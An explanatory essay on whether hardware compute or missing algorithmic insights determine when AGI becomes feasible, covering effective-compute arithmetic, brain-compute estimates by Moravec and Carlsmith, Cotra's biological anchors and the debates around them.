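# Algorithms or hardware: what determines when artificial general intelligence becomes feasible

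## What has to be true before general intelligence is feasible?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do, from bookkeeping to legal advice to scientific research. Building it requires algorithms, the methods by which a computer learns from data and applies what it has learned, and hardware to run them on. Each can partly make up for the other, since a better algorithm needs less computing to reach the same result, and cheap computing can compensate for an inefficient algorithm. Forecasters disagree about which is the tighter constraint. Some expect AGI to follow once computing is cheap enough. Others think researchers still lack the right algorithms, but they disagree about what is missing. It could be new insights, meaning ideas that let a system do more with the same resources, or integration, the engineering that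 makes known components work together in one system at scale.

### The threshold and its vagueness

The general intelligence threshold is the point at which an AI system can do nearly all of that cognitive work. It is reached once someone could build such a system, whether or not anyone uses it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, counted a task as feasible once a top-funded laboratory could get a machine to do it within a year if it wanted to.

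"Nearly all cognitive work" is still a loose phrase, and how it is interpreted can move a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 when the same would be true of every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks but by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The survey team could not explain the gap; some respondents may have been thinking of physical work, or of adoption instead of feasibility. The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% date for tasks 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

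Claims that AGI already exists have the same problem. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models, and Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks current systems do not qualify. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion, a standard that *A Definition of AGI* (2025) distinguishes from human-level ability. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario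 Analysis* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from such differences in definition.

A stricter threshold for general intelligence takes more computing to reach. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) compared a system able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, with one able to do practically all of them as well as a human professional. His best guess was that the second needs 10,000 times as much computing to train, after allowing for better algorithms, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Two forecasters who agree on every trend can therefore predict dates years apart if one of them has the weaker system in mind.

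### Training a system and running it

To train an AI model, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Running the trained model on a task is called inference. Analysts measure the computation used in both in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

Training a model takes far more compute than running it once. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while one running copy needs only a few dozen, according to *Train once, deploy many* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* gives a rule of thumb that the number of operations in a single inference is roughly the square root of the number used in training. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would then need something like 10¹³ FLOP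 for each inference. The rule holds for language models because training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data, while one inference takes about 2 × N. If developers increase the data in proportion to the parameters, training compute grows with the square of N and inference compute only with N. Over a model's lifetime, all its inferences together often use far more compute than training did, because users run the same model so many times.

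Building a general system depends mainly on training it, but using such systems to take over the world's cognitive work also depends on being able to run enough of them. Davidson says an AI can "perform" a task if it is good enough at it, and can "automate" the task only if there is also enough computing to run a copy for every person now doing it.

Arguments about AGI often concern only one of these costs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) focuses on the cost of running an AGI. In its calculation, chipmakers would have to improve manufacturing cost and energy efficiency 100-fold by 2043 if an AGI needs a thousandth of the computing of a human brain to do equivalent work, or about tenfold if it needs a ten-thousandth. Other forecasts combine both costs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system counts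 as AGI only if running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. The experts' median date of 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, is therefore partly a forecast of running costs.

Developers can also use more computing when a model runs to make up for less in training. A model gets better results without further training if it reasons at greater length, or tries many answers and keeps the best. Epoch AI estimated that 10 to 100 times more computing per inference can replace roughly a tenfold increase in training. Measurements in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, fit that estimate. A model with a tenth of the training compute matched a larger one on a set of hard science questions, but it had to produce 1.6 million tokens (words or pieces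 of words), compared with about 111,000 for the larger model. Epoch AI expected combinations of such techniques to reduce the training compute needed for ordinary tasks by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most.

So the amount of training a general system needs depends on how much its builders will spend to run it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the first human-level systems might therefore cost more to run than the people they could replace. Such systems would be uneconomic for most work despite their ability.

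### The feasibility condition

With a tolerable running cost settled, a simple inequality says when training a general system becomes possible:

**budget × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ compute required with base-year algorithms**

The budget is what a developer spends on computing for one training run. FLOP per dollar is hardware price-performance. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a method needs to reach a given level of performance, and it is set to 1 in the base year. If researchers find a way to get the same performance with a tenth of the computing, it rises to 10. The right-hand side is the amount of computing that would be enough with base-year algorithms.

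Multiplying the first two terms gives physical training compute, and including the third gives effective compute, the central quantity in Davidson's framework. The idea predates that framework. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, and divided the growth among cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms. Effective compute is harder to define precisely than a count of operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses that it is relative, because its value can change with the analyst's choice of reference model and performance measure.

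"More compute" can mean cheaper hardware or higher spending. When chips deliver more FLOP per dollar, every buyer gets more computing for the same money, whereas a bigger budget gives more only to the company that can fund it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts current growth at about 1.5× a year for chip performance per dollar and 3.5× for the cost of training a leading model. Multiplied, these rates come close to the 5× a year at which training compute has grown, so most of that growth comes from extra spending.

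Because the terms multiply, doubling algorithmic efficiency does as much for feasibility as doubling the budget or halving the price of computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later.

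### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency is 1. The run's effective compute is then 10²⁶ FLOP. If general intelligence requires 10³⁰ FLOP, the gap is 10,000×. Suppose also that each year price-performance grows by 1.35×, spending by 2.5× and algorithmic efficiency by 3×. Together they multiply effective compute by about 10 each year. The starting figures, the requirement and the growth rates are all invented for the arithmetic.

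To see how much each driver contributes, one takes logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

| Driver | Growth per year | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of growth | Growth over four years | Years to close 10,000× alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.35× | 0.130 | 13% | 3.3× | 31 |
| Spending | 2.5× | 0.398 | 40% | 39× | 10 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.477 | 47% | 81× | 8.4 |
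| All three | 10.1× | 1.005 | 100% | about 10,500× | 4 |

The gap closes in four years. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute grows more slowly, about threefold a year on average, and a gap of the same size takes eight years to close.

The last column also shows where free substitution stops being believable. Ten years of growth at 2.5× a year would raise the $100 million budget for a single training run to more than $950 billion. Algorithmic gains may also be limited. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, caps the total gain in algorithmic efficiency after 2025 at 100,000×, a figure it calls highly speculative.

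### Measuring a single improvement

The algorithmic term combines many separate improvements, and researchers need a common unit to compare them. Davidson and three co-authors proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same performance gain without the improvement. If a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP with a new technique performs as well as a model trained on 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without it, the gain is 5.

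Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied the measure to techniques that developers add after the main training. One example was Toolformer, a small language model taught to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain on those tests was above 20. This is only a lower bound, because the comparison relied on published results and nobody had trained a plain model that exactly matched Toolformer.

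The gain from an algorithmic improvement also depends on the task. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human examples and ratings so that it would follow instructions. This raised efficiency by a factor of more than 3,900 on instruction-following but did not improve it on many other language tests. A single number for algorithmic efficiency averages over such large differences, and the tasks that improve least may be the ones that matter for general intelligence.

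### Two ways the condition can fail

The inequality assumes that the right-hand side is finite. Davidson explicitly assumes that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI with the ideas of that year, given enough computing and two to five years to experiment with it. He built on an earlier forecasting model called Bio Anchors. According to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, however, Bio Anchors lets a forecaster assign some probability to the possibility that no amount of computing would have been enough.

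In that case, some insight is indispensable. It does not merely multiply the effect of computing power, because no amount of computing power is enough without it. For example, a single-layer perceptron cannot learn to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on, however long it trains. Adding a second layer makes this possible.

An ability that today's systems lack may need more training, or it may be impossible with current methods. Bach complains in Musser's article that an intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. The inequality can account for this inefficiency, since a system that learns from less would have a larger algorithmic term. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark. If more training would supply it, the right-hand side is finite; if not, the right-hand side is infinite for now. Today's failures alone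 cannot settle which is true, because an ability that more training would supply is also absent until that training is done.

The condition can also fail because its terms depend on each other. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) calls hardware and algorithms complements because some improvements help only in large training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress with too little data to test for this, and assumes that a year's improvement saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. Spending also links the terms. In Davidson's full simulation, it pays for research on chips and algorithms, and AI systems gradually take over part of that research. With his best-guess inputs, the 10,000× gap then closes in about five years instead of eight. But if a developer's budget stops growing, its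 algorithms may improve more slowly too, and then the 13, 40 and 47 per cent in the table no longer measure three separate contributions.

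## How much computing would general intelligence need?

The amount of computing that general intelligence requires is hard to estimate because nobody can measure it in a system that does not exist yet. People who regard hardware as the barrier have usually based their estimates on the human brain, which shows that some finite amount of computing is enough. They argue that a machine with the brain's capacity could do the same work if it had suitable software. On this view, artificial general intelligence has to wait until that capacity becomes affordable.

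### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina's function is unusually clear for part of the nervous system, and engineers had written vision programs that did similar work. By his account, the retina detects edges and motion at a million points in the image ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

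Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its special-purpose chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the comparison is weak support for his estimate.

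The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the computing power Moravec thought a human-level machine would need, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He doubted that anyone would spend so much to imitate one person, and thought such machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance was then doubling roughly every year, and by extrapolating from that rate he expected the necessary hardware to reach home computers before 2030.

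Moravec also used the history of AI to argue that hardware had held the field back. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet typical AI programs still ran at about a million instructions per second, because the number of research groups grew and each could afford only a cheaper machine. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and machines began to read text and recognise speech.

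The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, replied that these examples came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster machines would not necessarily help there. Moravec answered that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, though he accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers. In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg doubted that such a specialised tissue could represent the whole brain. He instead counted signals between groups of cortical neurons and estimated 10¹⁶ instructions per second, 100 times Moravec's figure.

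### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith (2020) tried to narrow the range in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough.

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the signals that neurons send each other. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he assumed that each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals across synapses per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This range holds only if it also covers the computing needed for learning and if the brain's slower chemical signalling adds little. Carlsmith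 thinks both are likely, but neuroscientists have not settled either.

Moravec's functional method takes a part of the brain whose work a computer can do and scales up the computing needed to the whole brain. His retina figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second, depending on whether one scales by volume, neurons or something else. However, the retina does much more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that reproduce more of its behaviour imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's comparison of image-recognition programs with the visual cortex gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he had to guess what share of the cortex does comparable work.

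Carlsmith based an upper limit on physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so even an ideal conventional computer could do no more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts. The limit is not certain, because the brain might avoid erasing bits in this way. Carlsmith only sketched the communication method, which compares how fast brains and computers move information. One such estimate is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, and another is 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

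Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. An amount that is enough may still be more than the minimum. In his analogy, a builder who counts the bricks in an existing bridge learns how many are enough, but not the fewest that would work.

In 2020 Nvidia's V100 chip cost about $10,000 and could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them, for $100,000, reached Carlsmith's central figure. A single B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, exceeds that figure, with about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI. Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, or about $1,300 to $1,800 per 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Moravec's hardware forecast was therefore close, although his instructions are not quite the same unit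 as these operations.

A brain-like system would need memory as well as speed. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, or 10¹⁴ bytes. Matching that would take more than 500 B200 chips, which each hold less than 200 gigabytes. Carlsmith deliberately left memory out and assumed there would be enough.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Even if hardware can run a brain-like system, someone still has to produce that system. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated the compute needed for training. Davidson later built on her model, known as Bio Anchors. Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not quite the same threshold as general intelligence, but she too used the human brain as a guide.

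She asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and answered in six ways, each based on a biological quantity.

The lifetime anchor gives the lowest estimate. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 10²⁴ FLOP in the billion seconds, or about 32 years, it takes to grow from infancy to peak productivity. Cotra raised this estimate about a thousandfold because AI systems learn far less efficiently than people. GPT-3, for instance, trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading. People are also born with abilities that evolution built in.

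Three neural network anchors ask instead what it would take to train a brain-sized model by existing methods. Cotra assumed that the model would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the time in which it handles as much data as a person handles in one second. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for less efficient design. If the model resembled existing networks it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and she used observed trends to estimate how many data points it would need. The calculation is then:

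**training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points**

The middle term is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model predicting the next word gets feedback at once, while one learning to run a company might wait years for it. With a median short horizon of 32 seconds, each data point takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a total of 10³¹ FLOP is enough for some 30 trillion of them. Cotra's median was about nine hours for the medium horizon and about a year for the long horizon. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

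The genome anchor still assumes the brain's rate of computation and a horizon of years, but it gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The anchor that requires the most computation is based on repeating evolution. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at a time. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

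| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning somewhat less efficient than a child's | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | As few parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback over months or years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
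| Evolution | A search as costly as natural selection | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough.

Cotra also adjusted the lifetime figure upward. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2019, at a cost of around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much computing could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and discounted values up to 10²⁷, which moved the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. But the computing may have been sufficient while nobody knew the right method. The adjustment is sound for estimating what the methods of 2020 would need, which was her aim, but it is weak evidence of the minimum that a better method would need.

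### From a requirement to a date

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra projected the three terms on the left of the inequality. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, and that the price of computing halves every two and a half years until it has fallen a millionfold. She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025, and assumed that spending on the largest run would then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year.

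A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor suggests that transformative AI would become affordable in the early 2040s. At AlphaStar's cost per FLOP, $1 billion buys 10²⁶ FLOP. If prices and algorithms each improve fourfold by 2025, the same money buys 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. The anchor requires about 20 million times more, and growth of 2.5× a year closes that gap in about 18 years, or a little longer once spending reaches its cap.

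Cotra's full model, which weighs all the anchors, gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 and, when she announced her *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, described the specific estimates as still in flux. She had moved her median to 2040 by August 2022, when she published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

The date depends as much on the growth rates as on the anchors. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required but replaced her growth rates with those forecast by superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) in a tournament on existential risk. This moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090.

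The writer Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but that she greatly underestimated gains in algorithmic efficiency. She had assumed about 30% a year, and the actual figure was nearer 200%. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for an image benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. Alexander puts the real growth of effective compute at 10.7× a year. When the analyst John Crox put such figures into Davidson's version of the model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

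Faster growth in effective compute also makes errors in the biological anchors less important, as long as the growth continues. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by seven or eight years if effective compute grows 2.5× a year, but by about three years if it grows 10.7× a year.

### Does the brain's computing tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imagined conversation in 1988, in which Moravec presents a book that projects strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's report repeats the error with more elaborate numbers. He argues that brains and AI systems use computing in different ways, so the amount one uses is a poor guide to how much the other needs. Similarly, a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody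 could have predicted when AGI would arrive from the date of the first computer with a 20-watt power supply.

The anchors give this some support, since the compute of one human lifetime and the compute of evolution differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and biology does not settle which of them an AI developer would have to match. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new method before brute force became affordable, which would make the calculation irrelevant. Cotra's model includes better algorithms only as a steady reduction in the compute needed for training, with no term for a discovery that changes what needs to be trained.

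Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had not made. She estimated when it would become affordable to reach transformative AI by training one huge model with the methods of 2020, but did not claim that developers would get there that way. If someone finds a cheaper route, transformative AI comes sooner. Karnofsky had already made the point in the title of a companion piece, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the weaknesses critics had pointed out but still found the method useful, because a bound can be informative even when nobody expects developers to take the route it is based on.

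Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. In his dialogue, a character representing Open Philanthropy suggests calling the estimate a soft upper bound, and Yudkowsky's own character concludes that even then it would reveal very little about when AGI will arrive. Karnofsky's upper bound, though perhaps a high one, holds only if the brute-force route would work at the sizes Cotra considered. Otherwise, the calculation gives the date at which developers could afford to try a method that would not produce AGI.

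### What the models of 2025 and 2026 used

The training compute of recent models gives a partial test. Epoch AI has estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has written that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to account for later improvements. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the gain was 240-fold for Grok 4 and about 730-fold for a 2026 model. Grok 4 then used roughly 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute, and a Claude model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP used a little less. An effective compute of 10²⁹ FLOP is about ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, a hundredth of the short-horizon median and less than a hundred-thousandth of the medium-horizon median.

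Whether these numbers count for or against an anchor depends on how close current systems are to general intelligence. If Brockman and Huang are right that AGI has arrived, the requirement was probably well below the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra weighted most heavily. If current systems do not qualify, as Bach says, the lifetime anchor's median was too low, and all the anchors that require more computing remain possible.

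Alexander thinks the evidence already rules out the short horizon. He notes that by early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet they were not AGI. But Cotra's horizon is how long a model must wait for feedback in training, not how long a person takes to do a task. Cotra herself suggested that skills learned from rapid feedback might carry over to longer tasks. Systems trained mostly to predict the next word can now do many tasks that take people hours, which is evidence that such skills do carry over and makes the short horizon more plausible.

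Neither side of the dispute was clearly right. Yudkowsky correctly said that Cotra's date was too late, but the error arose mainly because progress along the route she had described was faster than she projected. According to Alexander, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had appeared by early 2026. Karnofsky's ceiling has held so far, since systems have improved faster than the model projected, but the hardest test of it is still to come, because no one has trained a system with anything near the compute of the middle anchors. No one has confirmed the brain figures either. Crox's recalculation doesn't confirm them, because it changed the date by correcting growth rates and would have worked equally well with a requirement of similar size from another source.

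### Cheap to run, expensive to find

A chip that costs less than a car can exceed Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing speed needed to run a brain, while Cotra's estimates for training one far exceed anything a developer has attempted. These results are compatible because training a system can take far more computation than running it. In an example from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. Similarly, a single B200 is fast enough to run a brain-like system at Carlsmith's central estimate, but it would need about 140 million years to do the 10³¹ FLOP of Cotra's short-horizon anchor.

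A developer has to do that computing only once. Moravec expected that large computers at the factory would do the learning and that manufacturers would copy the result into robots with modest processors. People can't copy what they have learned into one another, so each child has to learn to read from the beginning.

Developing general intelligence may take computation to find a system worth training, as well as to train it. Cotra estimated that the human brain uses 10¹⁵ FLOP for a second of thought and 10²⁴ for a lifetime of learning, and that the evolutionary search that produced an animal able to learn so well used 10⁴¹. The last figure reflects both the inefficiency of the search and the difficulty of the problem. Ecology, rather than any need to save computation, determined the size of animal populations, and an animal's survival was a noisy signal of how well its brain worked. Cotra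 expected engineers to improve on both.

The result of evolution's search fits into a genome of about 750 megabytes. Someone who already knew an equally good way to learn would not have to repeat that search, and the training requirement could fall towards that of a single human lifetime, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand B200 chips at full speed could do that much computing in about five days. Epoch AI notes that Google's language model PaLM used more than twice as much in 2022. If a method as efficient as human learning exists for computers, the leading companies have for years had enough computing power to use it.

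## Why might ideas, and not hardware, be what is missing?

If the leading companies already have enough computing power for general intelligence, they must lack something else. They may be missing an insight, such as the core learning algorithm that turns experience into general ability. Researchers may already have the necessary components but not have integrated them. Or a design that is right on paper may fail in practice, for example because a very large training run becomes unstable.

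If an insight is missing, larger versions of today's systems should keep failing at the same kinds of task. A method that supplies the insight should usually beat them even in small experiments, although some methods show their advantage only at scale. If the difficulty is combining existing components, those components should already work separately, and the eventual breakthrough should contain little that is new. If the problem is faulty implementation, teams that use the same design should get very different results, and fixing faults should help more than changing the design.

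Google had an implementation problem when it trained PaLM in 2022. The model's error on its training data jumped about 20 times. Each time, the engineers restarted from a copy saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when the engineers fed them to a different saved copy, so the data alone did not cause the jumps. The workaround required no new theory of learning, but a team without it might have concluded that a network of that size could not learn.

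### An undiscovered learning algorithm

In *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, the pseudonymous blogger lsusr (2021) considered four possible reasons why nobody had built a superintelligence and rejected three. Data is not the obstacle, lsusr argued, because the internet holds more of it than a person's genome and life experience combined. Nor is hardware, because more of it would not bring existing algorithms to human level. The software should not be too complicated to write either, since the core algorithm of human learning would probably fit in a handful of scientific papers, though lsusr admitted that this was only gut instinct. The remaining reason was a lack of theory, since nobody knows how mammalian brains work.

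The step about hardware is the weakest. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson pointed out that existing algorithms might reach superintelligence with much more hardware, and better algorithms might reach it with existing hardware. If both are true, a new insight is only one of two routes, and the date depends on which is quicker. Hobson added that if the brain's algorithm turned out to be very complicated, engineers could use a different one. Evolution is a simple procedure, and it produced the brain.

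In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) makes a more detailed case for what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeats roughly the same structure about 100 million times, and he takes this as a sign that one learning algorithm handles vision, language and planning. The design of the whole brain also has to fit in the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans with this design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes infers that a compact and very general learning algorithm exists. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program with anything like human abilities, so he concludes that the algorithm is still undiscovered.

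Not everyone accepts that the cortex runs one simple learning algorithm. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this view with an older one, in which the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms that evolved for particular purposes. If the older view is right, there may be no simple core to find, and building a general system would be more like integrating many separate mechanisms. The size of the genome doesn't settle this, because 750 megabytes is enough for a program of many millions of lines. And even if the cortex does run one simple algorithm, large language models might reach the same abilities in another way. Byrnes believes they never will, but says he does not argue for this in the post.

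Byrnes expects an AGI to learn new kinds of work as people do, without engineers or other AI systems adapting it to each one. People all have nearly the same brain design, and someone who wants to become an industrial designer simply learns the job. He does not think integration is the answer, and he sees the enormous engineering effort that goes into language models as a way around the algorithm they lack.

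Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system, using a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. For PaLM, a thousandth is between 2 and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/400 of what the brain would perform in a human lifetime at Carlsmith's central estimate of its speed. Byrnes's figure depends on his own theory of what the brain computes, which nobody has confirmed.

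Byrnes argued in 2025 that such a powerful algorithm could exist even though nobody had found it, despite how much it would be worth. He compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved despite a $1 million prize. Mathematicians' failure to prove it did not mean that no proof existed, or that the proof had to be complicated. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A proof had therefore existed, undiscovered, for the 167 years since the conjecture was made. It is less clear that the proof is simple. It takes up 17 million lines of code, but a proof written for a computer has to spell out every step. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes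 independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes steering the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together.

The proof counts against another of Byrnes's expectations, that language models would help find the next kind of AI only in the way ordinary research tools such as Google do. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which is more than a search engine contributes. But learning algorithms may be harder for a model to discover than proofs, because testing one takes an experiment instead of a proof checker.

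### What LeCun and Sutton think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta to found AMI Labs, thinks AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He explains why in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A language model can give each possible next word a probability because its vocabulary is finite. A video has far too many possible next frames for that, and most of their detail is unpredictable. LeCun wants systems to learn an abstract representation that leaves out such detail, and to make their predictions using that representation. Physicists similarly predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature without tracking its molecules.

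LeCun's proposed method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains one network to produce the representation and another to predict within it. The two can "collapse" into a useless solution in which every input gets the same representation, which makes prediction trivial. Once trained, such a system could serve as a world model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. It could then plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal. LeCun says a pure language model does no such search, and that models that write many answers and pick the best do only a primitive version.

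LeCun also disagrees with lsusr about data. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The internet may therefore have enough data, but of the wrong kind.

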